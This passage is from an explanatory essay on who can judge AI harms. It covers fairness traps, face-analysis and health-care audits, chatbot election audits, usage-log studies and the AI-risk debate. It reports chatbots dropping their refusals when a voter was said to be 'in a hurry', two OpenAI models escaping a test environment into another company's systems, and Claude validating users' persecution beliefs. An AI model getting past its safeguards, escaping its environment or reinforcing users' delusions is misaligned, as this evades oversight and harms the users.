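*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) described five "traps" that computer scientists fall into when they try to build fair systems. At the time, many researchers treated fairness as a property of a model that they could write as a formula and check by comparing inputs with outputs. Selbst and colleagues argued that fairness is a property of whole systems, such as courts and employers, in which the model is only one part.

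Their main example is a tool that estimates the risk that a defendant released before trial will fail to appear in court. A judge sees the score and then releases the defendant, sets bail or orders detention.

Designers fall into the **framing trap** when they study a risk-assessment tool without considering how judges use it. Suppose the tool flags 30% of defendants in each of two racial groups as high risk, and its designers promise equal treatment on that basis. If the judge detains everyone flagged in one group but releases a third of those flagged in the other, the detention rates are 30% and 20%, even though the tool flagged both groups at the same rate. Selbst and colleagues cite research showing that judges do not follow such scores consistently.

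The **portability trap** is assuming that a tool that is fair in one place will be fair in another. People in a city may miss court hearings for different reasons than people in a rural county where the courthouse is 50 miles away, and the two communities may also disagree about what counts as unfair. A tool that properly accounts for conditions in one court will not transfer easily to the next, though programmers learn to value code that works anywhere.

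The **formalism trap** is to treat a mathematical definition of fairness as the whole of it. Definitions can also conflict. Suppose that 40% of defendants in one group would miss a hearing and 20% in another. In both groups the tool flags 60% of the people who would miss one, and 60% of the people it flags really would. By those two measures it treats the groups alike. Now consider the false alarms:

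false-alarm rate = people wrongly flagged ÷ people who would have appeared.

For every 1,000 defendants in the first group, 600 would have appeared, and the tool wrongly flags 160 of them, or 27%. In the second group it wrongly flags 80 of 800, or 10%. In a real dispute of this kind over COMPAS, a commercial risk score, journalists at ProPublica showed that its error rates differed by race, while its maker, Northpointe, argued that it was fair because it was equally accurate for each group. Mathematics can show that the definitions of fairness conflict, but not which one a court should prefer. Selbst and colleagues add that legality often depends on procedure as well as outcomes. An employer may lawfully dismiss a worker for poor performance but not for their race, although the worker loses the job either way.

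The **ripple effect trap** means overlooking how a tool changes the institution that adopts it. Judges may defer to a score because it looks rigorous, or resist it because a private company produced it. At sentencing, a dangerousness score can lead judges to focus on keeping offenders off the streets and give less attention to rehabilitation, deterrence and the other purposes of punishment, for which they have no score.

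Finally, designers fall into the **solutionism trap** when they never ask whether the court needs a tool at all. Selbst and colleagues point out that missing a court date may partly be a sign of poverty. If so, free transport to the courthouse might do more good than a better prediction.

The traps explain how a technically sound system can do harm, but the court example does not show how often this happens. An engineer with no career in sociology could learn enough to avoid several of the traps by spending some weeks talking to judges, clerks and defendants, which is roughly what Collins and Evans mean by interactional expertise. But the portability trap is inherent in a frontier developer's business, because the company sells one model to hospitals, banks and schools, and its researchers cannot get to know all of those places.

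### Gender Shades

The founding audits showed that outsiders could also measure the harms they suspected. Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, found that some companies' face-analysis software did not detect her face and others labelled it male, according to the *Gender Shades* project's web page. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) then tested whether the problem was general in their paper, also titled *Gender Shades*.

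The usual test photographs were of little help. *Gender Shades* reports that 79.6% of the people in one standard collection and 86.2% in another had lighter skin, so Buolamwini and Gebru built a new collection of 1,270 photographs of parliamentarians. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) lists the countries as Iceland, Finland, Sweden, Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa. Buolamwini and Gebru graded each person's skin on a scale that dermatologists use, and submitted the photographs to products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sold its product as Face++. The products only had to label each face male or female, so guessing would have been right about half the time.

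Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. They published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The table gives the share of faces that each product labelled wrongly.

| Product | Lighter-skinned men, first test | Darker-skinned women, first test | Darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
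| Face++ | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | not tested | not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | not tested | 31.4% |

All three companies in the first audit released new versions within seven months. Amazon and Kairos, which that audit had not named, still had high error rates. This suggests that public criticism prompted the three companies to improve, although nobody had measured Amazon's and Kairos's earlier performance. The three companies' engineers evidently could reduce the errors once they had a reason to look for them.

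Researchers at IBM then helped explain the disparity by altering the skin colour in photographs while leaving the faces otherwise unchanged. According to *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020), they found that skin type had a minimal effect on the classification. The disparity was real, but its cause was probably something other than skin colour alone, such as differences in facial features.

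Gebru worked at Microsoft Research when the paper appeared, and Microsoft was one of the companies it audited. danah boyd worked at both Microsoft Research and the research institute Data & Society when she helped to describe the five traps. This knowledge therefore came from people who were free to publish unflattering results, including some company employees, and "outside" describes them only loosely.

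A gender classifier's error rate is also a fact about a model, and lowering it does not settle whether anyone should use the product. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would withdraw gender classification from its face-analysis service. Harm from face recognition, a related technology that matches a photograph to a person, depends heavily on what people do with the match. The Algorithmic Justice League, the campaign group that Buolamwini founded, honoured Robert Williams in *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*. Police had arrested him in front of his family after a system misidentified him. A more accurate system would have made the mistaken arrest less likely, as would a rule that officers need other evidence before they arrest anyone.

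### An algorithm for allocating health care

Buolamwini and Gebru could do their audit with photographs and access to three commercial services, but Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues needed much more for *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019). They studied a commercial algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for a programme of extra care, such as additional nursing support. Patients with risk scores in the top 3% entered the programme automatically.

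Obermeyer and colleagues obtained records from a large teaching hospital covering 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients. The records contained the algorithm's scores, the information behind them and each patient's later health. At the threshold for automatic entry, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to receive the same help. If the hospital had selected equally sick patients regardless of race, the Black share of those who got extra care would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

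The algorithm's designers trained it to predict how much a patient would cost without using race, assuming that sicker patients cost more. But Black patients had less access to care, and the health system spent less on them than on equally ill White patients. The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for both groups, so a developer who checked only that would have found nothing wrong.

A health economist would quickly see that spending is a poor measure of need when some people struggle to get treatment. But nobody could have measured the effect from the algorithm's sales literature, or from test cases without the matching health records. The outsiders found the bias because a hospital, one of the developer's customers, gave them its internal data.

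Obermeyer and colleagues then approached the developer, whose staff repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. The two groups changed the algorithm to predict a combination of health and cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84%. The outside researchers found the problem and contributed much of the fix, but only the developer could check the finding nationally and change the product.

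### Chatbots and the 2026 midterms

Outside audits of current chatbots mostly resemble *Gender Shades*. Researchers ask questions whose answers they can check, then count the errors. The US midterm elections of November 2026 suited this method well because states publish their voting rules and candidate lists.

In *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026), Gardner and the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good describe a test of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. The non-profit commissioned the consultancy Dewey Square Group to run the test. The researchers took their questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions, to match what voters ask, and by late October had collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races.

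In an October sample, 13.9% of chatbot answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude gave a wrong or outdated answer one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. On questions asked in Spanish, the chatbots refused, failed or gave no answer 32% of the time, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

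The radio network NPR reported the findings the day before the election. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) also described NPR's own test of five chatbots, in which reporters posed as a liberal, an independent and a conservative voter in New York. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), all five at first refused to recommend candidates. Telling them the voter was "in a hurry" overcame most refusals, and every chatbot except Gemini then gave the liberal and conservative voters lists of names.

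In reply, OpenAI objected that NPR had set out to elicit a particular response and that most voters do not use ChatGPT in that way. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections. Meta pointed to its spending on safety and security. SpaceX, which makes Grok, did not respond.

Anthropic pointed out that part of the non-profit's test used Claude's developer interface, through which other companies build products, so some safeguards may not have been active. The non-profit answered that it had compared the interface with the public website and found similar results. Even if Anthropic was right about the safeguards, the errors would still matter to people who use Claude through another company's product. Anthropic also found that requests for advice on whom or what to vote for appeared in only about 0.01% of US Claude conversations during a week in late September.

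Anthropic's second point concerns something outsiders could not measure. A rough estimate of the damage needs three quantities:

misled voters = voters who ask × share of answers that could mislead × share who act on them without checking.

The outside test estimated the second quantity, and Anthropic could estimate the first for its own service. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) later reported that 0.51% of 250,000 conversations concerned elections or voting. Its *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) put the share on Election Day at more than 5%. A sample from September is therefore a poor guide to the days when a wrong answer could do the most damage. Most people wanted information, but they were much more likely to ask Claude to help them decide in judicial races and ballot measures, which voters tend to know less about. Neither the auditors nor the companies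 have shown how many people acted on a wrong answer. Finding out would require surveys of voters or help from election officials who see who turns up on the wrong day.

Other audits reached similar conclusions with different methods. For the Washington Post article *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) had six chatbots produce more than 3,000 guides for addresses in every US county. ChatGPT added a Missouri Senate race that did not exist, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced partnerships to supply reliable election information, but these did not prevent serious errors. The chatbots often repeated mistakes from websites that also seemed to have been written with AI. Testing a model by itself before release would miss this problem, because the websites did not exist until people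 had used AI to make them.

*Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports on a study in which nearly a third of AI answers about voting were incomplete or outdated. The figure is partly due to a strict standard, since it counts incomplete answers, which may contain no false statements.

These audits rarely compare chatbots with what voters would otherwise use. When NPR tested chatbots on foreign propaganda in August, they debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time. An educator quoted in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) said a teacher whose students did that well with a search engine would be delighted. Hsu reported in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that members of an MIT group thought it was too early to draw firm conclusions about chatbots' accuracy or bias, because they were still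 working out how to analyse the data rigorously.

Outside auditors have interests too. The head of Dewey's digital division said its data would help people prepare AI strategies, a service a consultancy could sell. The non-profit's questions about attacks on candidates covered only Democrats. Both facts are reasons to read the political findings with more care than the figures on voting rules, which concern fixed facts such as registration deadlines.

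### Which harms researchers study

Companies could know a great deal about social harm and still publish little about it. Strauss and colleagues examined data on five companies and six American universities up to March 2025. They found that the companies' safety research increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release. The companies paid less attention to bias than before, and they increasingly treated it as a matter of a model's personality instead of measuring whether the model makes more errors about some groups of people than about others. Almost all the influential work on ethics and bias in the sample came from universities.

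Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for eight high-stakes subjects connected with risks from using AI. These subjects accounted for 67 company papers (4%) and 217 university papers (6%). The table shows how many of every 1,000 papers on generative AI matched each subject, calculated from the study's totals.

| Subject | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| False statements and coding errors | 16 | 8 |
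| Medical settings | 6 | 15 |
| Finance | 6 | 10 |
| Misinformation | 5 | 15 |
| Audits, standards and disclosure | 5 | 4 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 3 | 4 |
| Copyright | 1 | 1 |

The 6% figure weakens the case of academics who present themselves as guardians of the public interest. More than nine in ten university papers also fell outside these areas, and universities gave no more attention than companies to persuasion or addiction. No paper in the sample dealt with addiction or romantic attachment to chatbots, although families had already sued the start-up Character.ai over chatbots that allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. Companies gave proportionally twice as much attention as universities to false statements and coding errors, which customers notice and complain about.

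These percentages are probably too low for both groups. The search for medical papers used words such as "hospital" and "clinician", so it would miss a paper whose abstract mentioned only patients. The sample also covers only papers about generative AI from institutions known for computer science. It leaves out organisations such as Data & Society, and it would miss a sociologist's study of a benefits office unless the abstract used a term such as "language model". The figures therefore describe the priorities of AI researchers better than those of scholars who specialise in social harm.

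Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk, though their counts cannot show why researchers chose their subjects. Commercial incentives fit the companies' interest in coding errors but explain less about the universities. A simpler reason there may be that researchers can test a model on public questions in an afternoon, while a study inside a hospital can take years and needs the hospital's permission.

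### What usage logs show

Company researchers have a good reply to the claim that outsiders understand social harm better. Frontier developers employ people who study society as well as people who train models, and only they hold complete records of how people use their services. Strauss and colleagues agree about the records, noting that independent researchers have had to work from press reports of incidents and from limited or old collections of conversations.

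*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026) analysed records of 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic and the others at the University of Toronto and the research group ACS. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's moral judgement with Claude's, or lead the user to act against their own values. They used an automated tool that rates and summarises conversations so that researchers need not read them.

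Severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common of the severe problems, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, or fewer than 1,500 in the sample. About one in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. The problems were more common in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. In some, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that others were persecuting them. In others, it wrote complete romantic messages for users and told them when to send them, over 50 to 100 or more exchanges. Some users, including one who remarked "it wasn't me", later regretted sending what Claude had drafted.

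The findings were unflattering to Anthropic. Users gave a thumbs-up to potentially harmful conversations more often than to ordinary ones, so training models to please users in the short term may make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues also found that such conversations became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025, though a change in who was giving feedback could explain the rise. No outside audit could have measured something this rare across so many real conversations. The study also addresses a subject almost absent from the papers Strauss and colleagues counted.

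But the logs leave out much of what happens. Privacy rules restricted the team to single conversations, so it could not follow a person over months. The team seldom saw what users did next, so it mostly measured the potential for harm. A psychiatrist who treats a patient with delusions, or a partner who received the scripted messages, may know how a particular case ended.

Strauss and colleagues note a second limit. The tool Anthropic uses for such studies covers people who use its app, but not businesses that build on its models. This matters for sociotechnical harm because the person harmed is often not the user. If an employer uses a model to reject job applicants, the applicants may never use it themselves. The developer might see the employer's requests, but it would not learn whether a rejected applicant was well qualified, appealed or found other work. As in the health-care case, the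 customer is more likely than the developer to have that information.

Outsiders can also collect some conversations themselves. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people donated their ChatGPT histories, each with at least 100 conversations, and answered questions about themselves. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) describes a similar collection from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, which spans several years and links conversations to each person's age, gender and country. With the users' consent, these researchers could follow individuals over time, which Sharma and colleagues could not. But their samples are far smaller than Sharma and colleagues', both projects recruited people through paid online platforms, and people with embarrassing histories are less likely to donate them.

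Companies can share data without publishing private conversations. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* used Anthropic's published statistics to study how Americans ask about politics, and found that they mostly sought information rather than recommendations. In such cases the company still decides what to release. Strauss and colleagues propose reducing that control. Approved academics would receive limited samples, accredited auditors would get fuller access under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand the records. The proposal would also protect companies from some legal liability for what the data revealed, since otherwise a developer that looked carefully for harm would be gathering evidence against itself.

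### The narrower *International AI Safety Report*

Academics who lead scientific assessments also decide which harms those assessments cover. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* discussed bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact. Bengio and colleagues left all four out of the scope of the 2026 edition, which focuses on "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities.

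They explained that, after extensive consultation, they expected a rigorous summary to be especially valuable where uncertainty is high. They also wanted to complement other work, including that of the UN's scientific panel. This makes some sense, because researchers have studied algorithmic bias for many years and a team of about 30 writers cannot cover everything well. The Report still covers some social questions, in sections on jobs and on risks to human autonomy.

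The division of labour depends on somebody else covering what the Report dropped. The UN panel's Preliminary Report did not do so, as Tucker and colleagues' criticism of its priorities showed. Oduro and colleagues conclude from two case studies, one of them a US government consortium on AI safety, that scholars of social harm also need lasting relationships with officials, and that explaining their findings in simpler language is not enough. A minister who wants to know whether hospitals are repeating the mistake that Obermeyer and colleagues found will probably have to commission a separate study, and the researchers will need the hospitals' records.

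## Which questions about AI risk are technical, and who may answer the rest?

A government deciding whether to slow frontier AI development has to work out what frontier models can do, how likely each harm is, who would suffer it and how much risk is acceptable. Company researchers know a lot about what their models can do. Judging how likely a harm is and who would suffer it also takes other kinds of knowledge, and no kind of expert can settle how much risk a society should accept.

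### Splitting up the decision

| Part of the decision | Who can help | Where their knowledge gives out |
|---|---|---|
| What can frontier models do? | Company researchers and outside testers | Abilities nobody has tested for, and models nobody has built |
| How likely is each harm? | The same people, together with specialists in biology, computer security, war or employment | Events that have never happened |
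| Who would bear it? | Economists, sociologists, doctors and the people affected | Effects that depend on laws and institutions still to come |
| How much risk is acceptable? | Experts can set out the options and their costs | The choice itself |

Capabilities are the most technical part of AI risk. Dawn Song, a computer security researcher at Meta, signed *Pacing the Frontier* and cited two tests in support, CyberGym and ExploitGym, in which AI agents found and exploited flaws in real software. Other specialists can run such tests and dispute the results.

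Likelihood is harder. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, his former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Hinton called that figure "not unreasonable" on British television, according to Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. An estimate of this kind combines several judgements:

P(extinction) = a × b × c × d,

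where a is the chance that AI becomes far more capable than people in that time, b the chance that people then lose control of it, c the chance that it goes on to attack them and they cannot stop it, and d the chance that nobody survives. If a is 80% and the others are 50% each, the result is 10%. If d is only 1%, the result is 0.2%.

Company researchers know most about a, and researchers who test models for safety can say something about b. But c depends partly on how governments and armies respond, and d on biology, geography and food supplies. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, concentrates on these later steps. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he accepts that AI will presumably become superintelligent eventually. He also thinks Coxon, who spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, can testify to what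 people there believe. He sees less reason to think they know how the world works outside their field, and says he has never seen anyone from their side explain convincingly how a superintelligent machine would kill every human.

One reply to Marcus is that specialists in war and disease have studied only human opponents and natural germs, and a more capable opponent might find methods they have not thought of. That possibility is a reason to distrust a very low value for d, but it does not support any particular high value. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for many years, says experts are divided between those who put the chance that AI destroys civilisation at 2–20% and those who put it above 90%. When informed people differ that much, a government cannot treat any one figure as a measurement.

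Agreement on the odds would still leave a choice. On a simple calculation, slowing down is worthwhile if

(p₁ − p₂) × L > C,

where p₁ is the probability of catastrophe at the present pace, p₂ the probability after a slowdown, L the loss in a catastrophe and C the cost of the delay. If a year's delay would cut the risk from 10% to 9%, it is worthwhile as long as the catastrophe would be more than 100 times as bad as the delay. If it would cut the risk from 0.2% to 0.18%, the catastrophe has to be 5,000 times as bad. Many people would say extinction is worse than that by any multiple. Others would give more weight to a patient who dies waiting for a medicine that faster AI research might have produced. The formula also adds everyone's losses together, so it hides who pays.

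Soares compares AI to a bridge that engineers would close at once if they disagreed about its safety in this way. But engineers can close a bridge without a public debate because society has already decided roughly how much risk a bridge may pose, which it has not done for AI.

A classification that sounds technical can also include a value judgment. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, giving evidence to the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, distinguished "mundane" issues such as privacy, algorithmic bias and unemployment from the bigger issues of existential risk. Calling an issue mundane is a judgment about how much it matters, and a man whom police arrested because of a false face match might disagree with it.

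### The pause letter of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter that more than 30,000 people signed. The signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not (Daily Nous, *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*, 2023).

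The research cited in the letter included a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, known as *Stochastic Parrots*. Four of its authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, published a reply on 31 March. They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including systems for telling real media from synthetic, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these, as Fox Business reported in *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They believed that AI was already causing harm through the acts of people and corporations that deploy automated systems. They wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices, according to *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, a summary by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded.

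They also objected to the philosophy they saw behind the letter, longtermism, which holds that protecting people in the distant future is a leading moral priority. Axbom (2023) quotes a passage in which the four associated the institute with a vision of enhanced "posthumans" who colonise space and create trillions of digital people. Mitchell told Reuters that the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters, and that ignoring active harms was a privilege some people did not have (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

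The reply mixed factual claims with moral ones. Gebru and her colleagues had studied how institutions use AI, so they spoke with authority when they traced present harms to companies' decisions. They had no comparable advantage in predicting what later models would be able to do. Their ranking of present harms above future ones was a moral judgement, as was the opposite ranking by the letter's signatories.

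*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) separates two disagreements that participants often conflated. The first is about how likely people are to build AI they cannot control. AI safety researchers mostly expect this to become possible if the technology keeps developing, while AI ethics researchers mostly consider the chance negligible for the foreseeable future. The second is moral. Safety researchers are mainly concerned with the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics researchers give priority to people who already carry most of the burdens.

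People's values are therefore hard to infer from the harm they work on. Someone who thinks uncontrollable AI is impossible will study present harms even if they care deeply about future generations. Bristow and colleagues also stress that the two camps are stereotypes and have much in common. Both want stronger regulation and assessments of AI's impact, and think companies usually fail to take their responsibilities seriously.

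### Does talk of extinction serve the companies?

Another argument against the warnings is that they benefit the companies that issue them. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that insiders who call their product a threat to humanity are also calling their work supremely important and worthy of huge investment. Marcus also believes a decade of such talk has made frontier developers richer and more powerful, although he thinks many of the people who warn of extinction mean it.

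Other critics worry more about distraction. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that a choice between apocalypse and redemption leads people to overlook data centres and AI weapons. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with the cigarette manufacturers who decided in December 1953 to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril writes that AI companies avoid regulation by the opposite method, filling public debate with possible future risks.

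AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* also objects that open letters from industry leaders limit who counts as an expert, and that a narrow group of executives and technologists then dominates the discussion of both risks and regulation. Ball found that journalists covering Coxon's resignation similarly assumed that the people who make AI must know best about its dangers.

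The *International AI Safety Report* dropped bias and privacy in 2026 to concentrate on emerging risks, which is some evidence of distraction, though its writers gave other reasons. But the cigarette comparison is weaker than it looks, because cigarette manufacturers cast doubt on evidence that their product was dangerous, while AI companies tell the public that theirs may be. Such warnings can attract investors, but they can also lead voters to ask for strict controls or a ban. The title of Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* is an example of the second response.

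A motive also doesn't show that a claim is false. Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could speak more freely about the dangers. Ball describes extinction by AI as a story the industry imposed, but his own examples of earlier warnings include a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, published a year before OpenAI existed.

The Oxford professors Brent Mittelstadt and Sandra Wachter have twice addressed warnings that AI is an existential risk. *No need to wait for the future* (2023) urged readers to recognise science fiction "dressed up as science" and attend to the problems of the day. *AI's existential crisis* (2026) argues that, since companies describe their own products as an existential risk, the people who pay for AI and sustain it should insist on more than the prospect of a richer economy. The newer argument holds whether or not the warnings are right, because the public is either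 paying for hype or bearing an enormous risk in return for a promise of economic growth.

### How the rival groups answered *Pacing the Frontier*

Much of the academic and ethical criticism came in September 2026, after Coxon's resignation, and addressed talk of extinction more than the July statement's request for tools to control the pace of AI development. The statement's signatories also included people who had studied AI's social effects. Laura Weidinger, known for her research on the ethical and social risks of language models, signed because she opposed a mindless race without assurances on governance, safety or the public interest, and she did not mention extinction.

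Academics outside the companies were divided. Walther (2026), in *Tech Companies Can't Stop an AI Apocalypse Alone*, shares the fear that AI could threaten humanity, but thinks the public cannot rely on a handful of companies to prevent it. Bender complained about how the news coverage "constructed" expertise. The psychologist Steven Pinker gave reasons why AI might not be so dangerous, and Alexander (2026) wrote a long reply, *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. Pinker teaches at Harvard and Alexander is a blogger and psychiatrist, so readers who judged by academic rank instead of the arguments would side with Pinker.

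Researchers who work on open models were more worried about a ban. In June, Lambert and Xu (2026) had warned in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* that new American rules might prohibit open models, deliberately or by accident. Nathan Lambert, who has helped build the fully open Olmo models, began an October guest lecture at Harvard, published as *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), by asking who should control AI and whether anyone can control an open platform at all. The second question matters for any slowdown, because rules that cover only closed models would give developers of open-weight models time to catch up, while rules that cover all models may require governments to restrict what researchers can download.

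Some people involved in open-weight research supported the statement. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote studies of emergent misalignment in small open models, signed it and said that a coordinated change of pace would be hard and would need preparation. Willison, an independent programmer who uses both open and closed models, thought recent progress in automating AI work explained why people were taking the risk more seriously. One of his examples was that Anthropic produced 80% of its code with its own programming agent.

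Soares, by contrast, thought the statement's wording was too soft for a technology that might kill everyone. In comments reproduced in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, he welcomed its candour about automated research but pointed out that "emerging risks" could mean anything from today's security failures to the replacement of humanity. This vagueness helped people with different beliefs sign the same text, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of how many signatories expect a catastrophe.

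People who do expect one still disagree about policy. On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay on pacing. Lifland (2026) answered it in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* for the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts and plans for advanced AI. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, while Lifland wants one as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China.

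Different people could help settle different parts of their dispute. Lifland thinks that making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slower development, while Amodei seems to think that the right choices at home could make the risk very small. Alignment researchers can debate that. Lifland also believes that America's lead over China is much shorter than the time required, so only an international deal would be enough. Whether China would agree to one is a question for people who study its government, which has called the pacing proposals a "Cold War tactic", according to the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. Amodei also values AI's benefits and keeping authoritarian states from building it first. Other people may weigh those things differently even if they accept his facts.

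### Why fears of losing control gained support

Many academics held these fears before the 2026 statement. In October 2023, Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers warned that people might irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI (The Next Web, *'We may irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI,' warn top academics*, 2023). Bengio has worked mainly at a university, so a company salary cannot explain his opinion.

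In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and entered another company's systems. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who had previously thought it premature to make companies slow down, wrote afterwards that OpenAI in particular might have to halt and fix severe problems. The incident is direct evidence about b in the formula above, the chance of losing control, because the models did something their developer had not intended and did not notice for days. It provides much less evidence about c and d, since people stopped the intrusion and nobody died.

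The left-wing press, where much of the criticism appeared, was also divided. On the day Lennard called such warnings a distraction, Futrelle's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026) cited recent reports of AI's destructive power, told readers of The Nation to be afraid, and called for aggressive regulation.

Some critics had also underrated the technology. The reply to the pause letter described "human-competitive intelligence" as imagined, and Bristow and colleagues report that another critic dismissed language models as "spicy autocorrect". By September 2026 an OpenAI model had proved a result about fluid equations that mathematicians had sought for decades. Bender had said in 2023, as quoted in Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, that nobody was developing a "digital mind". The proof does not refute her claim, because a system might solve hard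 problems without having a mind.

In May 2026 Bender described company warnings as part of a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). She may be right about abilities for which companies have published no evidence, but the description is harder to defend for abilities that outsiders have seen for themselves. A critic who is wrong about capabilities may still be right about labour conditions or wrongful arrests, which these scholars had studied.

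### What AI researchers worry about

Both sides of these disputes appeal to "experts". In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI researchers share one view of the risks. The University College London team emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online between January 2020 and February 2024. The survey ran for a month in June and July 2024, and 4,260 people, about 4% of those invited, gave usable responses. Of the respondents, 77% worked in universities or research organisations, and a quarter were based in the United States.

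The main question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Respondents answered in their own words, and the team sorted the answers into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each answer. No worry dominated. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Bias accounted for 4.5% and existential risk for 3.4%.

O'Donovan and colleagues treat the low figure for existential risk as a corrective to the focus on extreme, speculative dangers. But they counted "alignment and control" separately, at 4.0%. Adding the two gives up to 7.4%, about the same as the figure for jobs. They also asked respondents for their single greatest worry, not how likely an event is. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 5% or 10% chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power, depending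 on the exact question. A researcher could give that answer and still worry most about misinformation, because it is already happening.

O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the 2023 survey for treating its respondents as if they had special knowledge of the future. Their criticism has some merit, since publishing a paper on image recognition does not qualify anyone to forecast human extinction. It also applies to their own survey if readers treat the surveyed researchers' worries as evidence of which harms are most serious.

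To compare researchers with the public, the team repeated questions from a 2023 survey by the UK's Office for National Statistics.

| Opinion | AI researchers, 2024 | UK public, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits outweigh or equal the risks | 87% | 57% |
| Risks outweigh the benefits | 9% | 28% |
| AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives | under 1% | 36% |

Researchers and the public differed much more about benefits than about harms. From a list of negative effects, both groups' top three choices were disinformation, use of data without consent and cybercrime. The public's next choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was less social contact. On average, researchers cared less than the public about whether an AI system's decisions could be explained. The comparison is rough because the researchers came from 92 countries, though those in the UK gave broadly similar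 answers to the rest.

Researchers also disagreed among themselves. Half thought that artificial general intelligence, which the survey did not define, was inevitable, and a quarter did not. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%) and less likely to name hype (2% against 10%). Women were twice as likely as men to name bias. Industry researchers were more likely than academics to say that the public worries too much, but similar shares of academics (47%) and industry researchers (43%) thought AI companies should need explicit permission to train on people's work.

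"Experts say" is therefore a poor summary of what AI researchers believe. The survey is less informative about staff at frontier developers, because it did not separate them from other industry respondents. It also predates the incidents of 2026, which may have changed many people's minds.

### Experts by experience

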